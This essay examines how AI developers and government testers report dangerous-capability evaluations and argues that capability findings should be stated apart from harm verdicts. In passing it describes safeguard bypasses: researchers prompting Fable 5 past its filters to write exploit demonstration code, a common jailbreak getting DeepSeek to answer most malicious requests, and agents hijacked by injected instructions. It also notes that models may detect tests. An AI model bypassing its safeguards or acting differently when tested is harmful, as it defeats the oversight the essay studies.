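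Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the sections on hacking. OpenAI relied on its models not doing well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. But its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be worrying. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved two of four network puzzles, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For three simulated networks, it wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman thought Google's scores were at least low enough to support its verdict, although Google also gave no threshold.

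The essay also discussed elicitation, which can change scores greatly. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, though METR had earlier got 0.51 with the same model. Google DeepMind recalculated a score to allow several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believed Meta was right that its model was not dangerous, but Meta had based that verdict on tests that could not support it.

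One reader replied beneath the essay that very high thresholds may be reasonable, because tests do not require long-term memory or continual learning and so exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice. That is a fair reason to discount a strong score. A developer could include this kind of argument in its report, where outsiders could examine it, but the 2025 reports generally did not. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that the tests had much effect on companies' decisions. He asked only that companies publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and specify what would change their minds.

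### What has improved and what has not

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared the evaluation reporting of eight developers in November 2025. Its comparison covers developers that Stein-Perlman mentioned only briefly or not at all, and it shows how far practice varied:

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological reporting, by the institute's account |
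|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests against two policy levels, with human baselines and score thresholds |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | "Treated as High", with expert baselines and an outside evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the "alert threshold", an early warning set under the policy level |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Four named benchmarks with scores, but no policy category |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A mention of expert-designed tests, with no method, scope or category |
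| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No description of any such tests |

xAI's card had test results without a harm verdict, so outsiders could form their own view but could not check the company's. Meta disclosed that it had run tests and little else. Google's alert threshold lets the company report something between "safe" and "dangerous". In the hacking section, Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold without reaching the policy level, and Google reported both facts. The institute also credits the Gemini card with human and expert baselines, which Stein-Perlman had found missing five months or so before. Several of these developers have brought out newer models since, so the table describes their practice in 2025.

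The institute recorded what each report contained, which doesn't show whether the verdict followed from those contents. A card could include every item in the comparison and still have the faults that Stein-Perlman described.

By 2026, some of those faults had disappeared. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic specifies in advance the score it would consider notable on each CB-1 test, and it ran the tests most likely to trigger refusals on an earlier version of the model without trained safeguards. Experts rated the model's help on a fixed scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median was 2, one of three chemists gave it 0, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Since CB-2 is about replacing world-leading experts, readers can see how the ratings relate to the verdict and can dispute that link.

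Anthropic is also more open about weak tests. Stein-Perlman complained that the company once called a biology benchmark too saturated to rule anything out, then used it for Claude 4 without repeating the warning. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it will retire the DNA screening test because a high score may not mean the designs would work in a laboratory.

The dispute over o3 was never really settled. OpenAI and Anthropic both began to treat their strongest models as over the lower biological threshold, so they no longer had to explain why strong scores at that level were compatible with safety. The same question now arises at CB-2. In November 2026 Mowshowitz asked for a number that would trigger that threshold, almost the same request Stein-Perlman had made the year before. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, recommends that Anthropic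 develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand its tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Its reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from the Opus 4.8 card in May.

Comparisons with the previous model have, if anything, become more common, and they appear even in claims about safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who wants to know how often Astra still gives a harmful answer needs an absolute rate.

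### Why developers keep the explanation short

Some of the reasons for leaving out detail are good. Samadi accepts that no card could reproduce the full internal record, and asks only that readers be able to reconstruct the main steps from the test to the judgment about remaining risk. In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic argues that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, deciding precisely whether the model has crossed it is "less consequential", so Anthropic may discuss the question in less detail. It also skips expensive work such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the capability frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment.

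Anthropic's decision to shorten the capability finding makes sense for its release committee, whose decision would be the same either way. It works less well for a government planning its vaccine stocks, or for anyone who wants to know what happens if the safeguards fail, because they mainly need the capability finding. Anthropic covers some of this in its separate Risk Reports.

Publishing details can also be dangerous. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats out of a version of the model without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. In the passage Turner reproduces, OpenAI withholds the specific findings because they might draw attention to harmful biological insights, and it quotes the experts' "overall verdict" that the model struggles to combine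 known concepts into novel threats. In the terms used here, this is a fairly clear capability finding, but it rests on two people and one style of prompting, and outsiders have to take it on trust. OpenAI could probably have disclosed more about the method without risk, such as how many hours the experts spent and how they judged novelty. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) at least has a section on what the company redacts, so readers know where to look for the policy.

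Time is also a constraint. Anthropic published cards for six releases between 28 May and 22 September 2026, and the Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages. Its Opus 4.6 card, from February, already included a section "on evaluation integrity under time pressure". Outside testers work to the same schedule, and METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. OpenAI's cards tend to be shorter, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called one of them "stingy" next to Anthropic's. A hurried team can still separate capability findings from harm verdicts, since the plainer wording suggested above for Opus 5.5 is hardly longer than the original.

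### Cards and reports that keep the parts apart

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 summarizes its findings without using the category. Anthropic writes that the model provides "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. "Limited" is vague, but readers can tell which group each claim is about and what Anthropic is uncertain about.

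Anthropic also explained its restrictions on Fable 5 separately from its verdict that the model was below CB-2. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that, despite that verdict, the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research and because several states probably have active weapons programmes that such a model could accelerate. Someone who disagrees with the CB-2 verdict can still assess that argument, as can a biologist who thinks the block went too far.

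On a test of how well it could run a covert influence campaign, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its harm thresholds. Anthropic reported the score in the system card but classified the result as inconclusive because the test looked saturated and the targets were simulated people. When OpenAI announced Astra's hacking scores, it also qualified them, noting that they came from a version with special access for security work and that the default product would not show the same abilities.

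Outside testers find it easier to separate findings from verdicts because they do not have to decide whether to release the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests and that the model was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. This finding describes the unfiltered model, and readers can accept it whatever they think of OpenAI's "High" rating. METR (2026) went further in its summary for the Opus 5.5 card. It said it was trying to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it said so. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR approved it.

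## What happens to decisions when the two are merged

The best evidence that a report's wording can mislead comes from medicine, where researchers have given different groups of readers the same results with different conclusions. The evidence from AI is much weaker. It consists of a few cases in which a government or company acted after a test, and it usually had other possible reasons for acting.

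### Experiments with medical readers

Medical researchers call it "spin" when a report makes a treatment look better than the results justify. A typical example is an abstract that calls a drug promising even though the trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of abstracts (53 of 93) from heart trials whose main result was not significant.

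Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects readers in a randomized trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014). They took abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results and rewrote each one without the spin. Half of the 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one, and all rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Those who read the spin rated it 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they also thought the trial was less rigorous and so may have noticed that something was wrong.

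That is a small effect, and later results are mixed. *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians* (Shinohara et al., 2017) reports a similar trial with clinicians in Japan, which found no significant difference in how beneficial they thought the treatment was. Boutron and another team tested news stories on patients and carers in three trials published in 2019, and spin raised the ratings by about two points out of ten. Lay readers may be easier to sway than clinicians, although the news stories also differed from the abstracts in other ways.

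These trials measured opinions, so they don't show that any doctor prescribed differently. Spin also means a conclusion that the results don't support, whereas "High" might be a sound verdict on Model A. A closer test would show half the readers "122 of 200 correct, against an expert average of 22%" and the other half the same line followed by "High", then ask both groups how much the model could help a novice. Without results from such a test, any claim about readers of system cards is an extrapolation from medicine.

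### Cancer hazard classes

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and activities by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how many cancers they cause. Group 1 contains those with sufficient evidence.

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco and asbestos. The Guardian's headline was "Processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes – WHO". IARC had explained in a published Q&A that substances in the same group are not necessarily equally dangerous. It cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, and tobacco about a million. Within days the WHO had to add that the review did not ask people to stop eating processed meat.

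Others made the headline's mistake too. Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi (2014), in *Do People Understand IARC's 2B Categorization of RF Fields From Cell Phones?*, studied how people online understood IARC's announcement that mobile phone radiation was "possibly carcinogenic". Most misunderstood how likely it was that phones cause cancer, and they greatly overestimated the size of the possible risk.

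Readers can easily make the same mistake with capability thresholds, as Android Central did when it called OpenAI's Critical level a "threat level". Like Group 1, Critical includes no estimate of how much harm will follow.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, includes some useful security findings. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, the same model answered 94% of overtly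 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The announcement also contains two harm verdicts. CAISI cautiously said that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further, saying DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one Chinese company cannot support a claim about foreign AI in general. Lutnick also inferred danger from poor performance, whereas in most dangerous capability evaluations a weaker model is considered safer.

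Journalists mostly repeated the verdicts along with the figures. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* both dropped the word "may". Axios also quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

Congress then restricted DeepSeek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the annual defence law stops the Defense Department from using it, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* records a similar ban for intelligence agencies. Lawmakers had already wanted a ban for months for a different reason, so the evaluation may not have caused these restrictions. *A new bill would ban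 DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) described a February 2025 bill that responded to fears about the app sending data to a Chinese telecoms company. In August, members of the US Senate (2025) asked Lutnick about data reaching Chinese servers and about possible backdoors.

CAISI's key findings do not cover where users' data goes, and the defence law applies to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea whatever its test scores. The evaluation probably gave people who already wanted a ban another argument for it.

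CAISI's later reports on Chinese models, one of them written with UK AISI, are more descriptive:

| Published | Model | Main claim | Statement about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption | "May pose a risk" to national security; Lutnick adds "dangerous" |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | None |
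| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | None overall, but safeguards and security are "mixed" |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the frontier in cyberattack tests | Able to attack small, weakly defended networks |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall assessment, its own results and the developer's claims in separate rows. It also warns that its biology test measures whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are correct. This warning gives readers less reason to assume that a model that complies also knows the biology.

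News coverage changed too. Digital Watch's 2025 article repeated the risk verdict, but its later article, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, repeated the descriptive finding. Two articles are only weak evidence that journalists repeat whatever a report puts first.

Politicians still reached their own verdicts when the reports were plainer. On 29 July 2026, three weeks after the date on the GLM-5.2 assessment, Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to extend the bans to more Chinese models and to government contractors. His letter (Cotton, 2026) cites news articles, a consultancy and a congressional commission, but none of CAISI's evaluations.

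### The restriction and return of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, in the first sentence of its announcement, called it a model "we've made safe for general use". Further down, Anthropic wrote that the hacking and biology skills of such models posed "a substantial risk of uplift" to malicious users. The word "safe" therefore applied to a very capable model together with its safeguards, and the verdict depended on those safeguards working.

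Two days later Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to comply because of a "national security threat", with no further details. That evening the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive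 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern.

Amazon had found that one technique could get a certain kind of output past the filters. To judge whether this threatened national security, officials also needed to know whether the output gave attackers anything they could not easily get elsewhere. When Anthropic tested this afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with Amazon's report.

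If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, this was a false alarm, and users lost nearly three weeks of access because of it. But the government's evidence is not public, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The government may also have been worried about more than these vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. On this view, even a harmless bypass matters, because it suggests the filters might fail on something worse.

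Politics may also have played a part, so a clearer report from Amazon might have changed nothing. The Decoder relays a suggestion that the White House wanted to send a message. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter flags more harmless coding requests, so customers now get extra refusals because of a bypass that Anthropic believes gave attackers nothing new.

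Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting one that would score four things separately: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparison holds up, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. An official who doubted that could repeat the comparison on other models, and that dispute would be much easier to settle than one about whether Fable 5 threatens national security.

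### Looser biology filters

At launch, Anthropic's system passed nearly all biology questions sent to Fable 5 to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a retrained filter had cut these "fallbacks" by about 85%. It repeated in the same announcement that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", so readers could see that Anthropic had changed its decision about restricting the model but not its finding about what the model could do.

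Readers could not tell how much protection Anthropic had given up, if any. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends, but it gave no rate for harmful requests that get through. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 biology questions and the new one diverts 150. If the other 850 all came from people asking about their blood tests, the filter has become more accurate. If five of them came from someone trying to make a weapon, Anthropic has accepted a real risk in exchange for convenience. The reduction is 85% in either case, so biosecurity officials can't use that figure to judge the added risk, although it does help customers judge the benefit.

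The headline of The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* presented the change as a trade of safety for access, but Anthropic's figures cannot show whether this is true. A drug company could also easily misunderstand the headline's claim that Anthropic "reopens biology", because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

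### False comfort

A reassuring verdict can do more harm than an alarming one, because people who believe it may see no reason to look again. In 1989, for example, a scientific working party advised the British government that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years, usually without the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a human brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. It found that people had cited the scientists' provisional opinion as though it were a certainty.

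An AI report can leave room for the same error even if every statement in it is true. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) opens with the finding that this Chinese model performs "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The report discloses only near the end that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying, and the developer planned to release the weights for anyone to download within days.

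The security manager of a small firm should care much more about the one complete attack in ten than about the gap to the frontier. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten such networks has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. The evaluation's ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. Real networks may also be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Still, the average of 17 steps doesn't show the result that matters most to this manager, though we don't know whether it misled anyone.

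### The case for a plain verdict

Some people will object that decision-makers need a verdict and do not have time to reach one from the evidence. US officials issued an export order about a day after Amazon's warning. Nobody working that fast will read a 200-page system card, and a minister cannot tell from "122 of 200" whether to act. If the developer leaves out the verdict, a journalist or senator who knows less about the model will supply one.

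Bare scores can mislead too. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used tests it had committed to in advance, some not public, and put the model about eight months behind. Even if every score in DeepSeek's report were accurate, the choice of tests would still give readers the wrong impression.

In 1995 British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) explains that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the following year England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions. The warning was accurate, but it did damage because it left out the two rates. The announcement about DeepSeek's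 models also leaves out the rates when it reports that they were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, but it includes them where it compares 94% with 8%.

These are good reasons to include a verdict, and the spin trials are not evidence against doing so, because they compared misleading conclusions with accurate ones and did not test whether readers do better with no conclusion at all. But a developer can include a verdict without leaving out the finding, and can put both in the opening lines for readers in a hurry. For Kimi K3, the first line could have been "Well behind the best models, but completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts."

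## Writing a capability finding that stands on its own

A one-line finding at the top of a report is useful only if readers can look up how the testers arrived at it. Someone who rejects the "High" rating for Model A may still want to use its score of 61%. To do so, they need to know which version the developer tested, how the developer marked the answers and who the experts were.

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is the most detailed list of what to include. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Groups 1 to 5 cover the purpose of the test, the questions and marking, the model and its setup, the scores, and the comparison with people. Group 6 covers the developer's conclusions about risk. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version.

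Under STREAM, developers must put all of this in a single document, so they get no credit for a human baseline that appears only in a benchmark's original paper. They may leave out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. STREAM rates the reporting and not the test, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. Most of the criteria would also suit a hacking test.

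### What the test is for

Group 1 starts with the capability that the test measures and the threat model behind it. These details explain why the testers chose these questions and what they left out, though they may also look like material for a risk estimate. In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues say that a virology test does not specifically cover pathogens people have used as weapons. Without that sentence, a reader could easily mistake the score for a measure of weapons knowledge.

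They also imagine a test in which about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would never need. If 60 of Model A's 200 questions were of this kind and the model got 55 of them right, it would have scored 67 out of 140, or 48%, on the rest. The overall score of 61% would still be accurate, but it would overstate the skill the developer was worried about.

Developers should also publish at least one question with a sample answer, and say whether that question is typical. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a question and still show how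 hard it is. For test sets too sensitive to publish, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, suggests made-up examples and an account of how the evaluators built and checked the set.

The remaining criterion in group 1 concerns which scores would count for or against a capability. A reader can use the finding without accepting the developer's thresholds.

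### Questions and marking

Group 2 covers the number of questions, the form of the answers and how they were marked. If the developer used only part of a longer test, it should explain how it chose that part, since choosing unusually hard questions would make any model look weak.

A test's answer format can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at laboratory troubleshooting.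 The models may have tied because 59% was about as high as the easier version could measure.

OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. The two versions also had slightly different questions. But OpenAI could have added a sentence on how the single-answer format might affect the scores, to warn readers not to read much into the tie. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for another test in the same report, one it had changed from multiple choice to open answers.

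If people mark the open-ended answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to give the markers' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another AI model marks the answers, the developer should name that model and report how well its marks matched those of human experts, because automated markers sometimes recognise answers from their own model family and give them higher marks.

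Marking rules can affect a score as much as a real change in ability. Suppose that in 20 of its 122 correct answers, Model A listed the true cause of the failure among several wrong ones. A strict marker would reject those answers, lowering the score from 61% to 51%. Developers should also disclose how many questions they threw out because the markers disagreed, since these may well have been the hardest.

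### Which version, and with which safeguards

Group 3 is about the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, covers several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all with the same underlying model. One had its biological content filters switched off, another had neither filters nor trained refusals on biology, and others had the full protections of the released product.

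On a test of whether the model would help with a task open to misuse, the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant without filters rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant. That variant and all the variants with full protections refused every time. The sentence "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" would therefore have been true of only some variants.

SecureBio reported its knowledge scores just as carefully. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the first variant without filters scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on an updated version that makes answers harder to guess by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. SecureBio stated that these scores exclude refused questions and do not measure the help available to users of the protected product.

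Excluding refusals can change a score substantially. If Model A had refused 160 of its 200 questions and got 32 of the other 40 right, the developer could report a score of 80%, or 16% if it counted refusals as failures. SecureBio encountered a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The older Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a set of questions about human pathogens, but it had refused over 90% of them, and the few it answered may have been the easier ones. SecureBio put a warning sign beside such scores in its charts.

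*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, applies the same principle to how harmful a model's answers are. It pairs the average severity of the answers with the refusal rate, because severity alone cannot distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. The developer also has to define what counts as a refusal, since GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes declined a request and then provided part of the answer anyway.

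### How hard the testers tried

The last criterion in group 3 is elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the prompts, tools, number of attempts and compute limits, and for details of any fine-tuning. Their hypothetical model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% with extra supporting software, longer time limits and the best of five attempts. Either figure could be the right one to report, depending on how much effort the developer thinks a real user would make, but neither means much unless the report also states the conditions.

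Stating the test conditions matters most when a model fails. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. A developer that stopped at 10 million might have reported that its model could not carry out the attack, when the tests showed only that it had not done so within that budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports from the institute's research that models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

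Testers can also make a model look better than it is. If they try many prompts on the questions they later use for the final score, they may pick one that happens to suit those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

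Holding out questions for the final score makes the result less precise. If Model A's developer kept 60 of the 200 questions for the final score and the model got 37 right, the 95% interval would be 49% to 73%, much wider than with all 200. It would be better to write the prompts using a separate set of questions, if the developer has one.

The International Network also recommends reporting any signs that the model detected it was being tested, which STREAM does not cover. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would with a real user, and it may detect the test without mentioning it.

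### Scores and their uncertainty

Group 4 calls for a representative score, usually the average. It often calls for the best result too, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. Developers should also report results under other conditions, such as with and without tools, or say that they tested no others. Each score needs a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs.

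Model A answered 122 of 200 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 67% using Wilson's formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this formula, among other methods, for small question sets. The usual textbook formula gives 54% to 68%, so the choice hardly matters for this score.

The choice of interval formula matters a great deal for a score near zero. For Model A's 20 failures on the hacking task, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved that the model would never succeed. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 16%, which does not exclude the worrying rate of 15%. The earlier limit of 14% did exclude it, because it was a one-sided limit, which bounds only how high the true rate might be. Evaluators therefore have to name the method when they report the finding.

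Readers also need to know which kind of accuracy the interval describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, on the Virology Capabilities Test after running all 322 questions at least ten times. A margin that small can only describe how consistent the model was on those particular questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the virology problems the testers might have set, the 95% margin is about five points either way.

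The same distinction affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test. With enough runs, that difference could be reliable for these questions, but it might not be good evidence that the newer model is better at virology in general. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and was right not to make much of the gain, especially as the newer model did worse on two of the other tests.

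All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose Model A's 200 questions describe only 40 experiments, with five questions about each, and the model tends to understand an experiment fully or not at all. In the worst case the developer has only 40 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval widens to about 46% to 75%. The whole interval is still far above the experts' 22%, but it would be too wide to show that Model A is better than a rival that scored 55%.

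### The people in the comparison

Group 5 covers the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, what tools they could use and what they stood to gain by doing well. A tired or badly paid expert will score lower, which makes the model look more skilled than it is.

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included a chart that compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published sources, which showed that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This finding is much more informative, and Google could have reported it without changing its verdict.

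The added baseline has its own flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose. The experts took the harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. Some of Gemini's lead on that test must come from this difference in format. When o3 took the harder version instead of the easier one, its score fell by 15 points.

Experts also differ from one another. In the sample text for STREAM, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of 52% to 72%, so a score of 58% would not show that a model is below expert level. The microbiologists among them average 71% on questions in their own specialty and 58% on another part of the test. In practice, experts often answer only some of the questions. On one of the tests that SecureBio gave GPT-5.5, the only expert who beat the model had answered only two questions.

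A developer without a human baseline has to explain why, and offer readers something else to compare the score with. McCaslin and colleagues accept reasons such as legal limits on who may see the questions, or earlier models that already far outscored people. For the comparison, the developer could ask a panel of specialists what people with different scores could do. Asking the panel how worrying a score is may bring the harm verdict back into the finding.

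### How three reports did in 2025

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most of the tests, two of them scored the reporting independently, then settled their disagreements together with the third. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Two of the three had led the work on STREAM and the third was a co-author, so this was not an outside trial of the standard.

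At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, and eight in full. But no single report came close to that for any one test:

| Report | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The developers left out different information. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have followed a competitor's example to add what was missing. No report included a sample question or a full account of elicitation, which suggests that these are harder to provide or that developers are more reluctant to publish them.

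The scores cover reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose the companies because their reports were among the most detailed. Version 1 of STREAM still appears to be the latest, and nobody seems to have published a similar scoring of the 2026 system cards, so it is hard to say how much the standard has changed what developers write.

### Model A's finding in two sentences

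To write the finding for Model A, the developer first has to collect the details. These are invented, like the model:

| Part of the record | Model A |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding the cause of a failed experiment from a written description |
| Questions | 200 on unrelated experiments, with free-text answers, one attempt at each |
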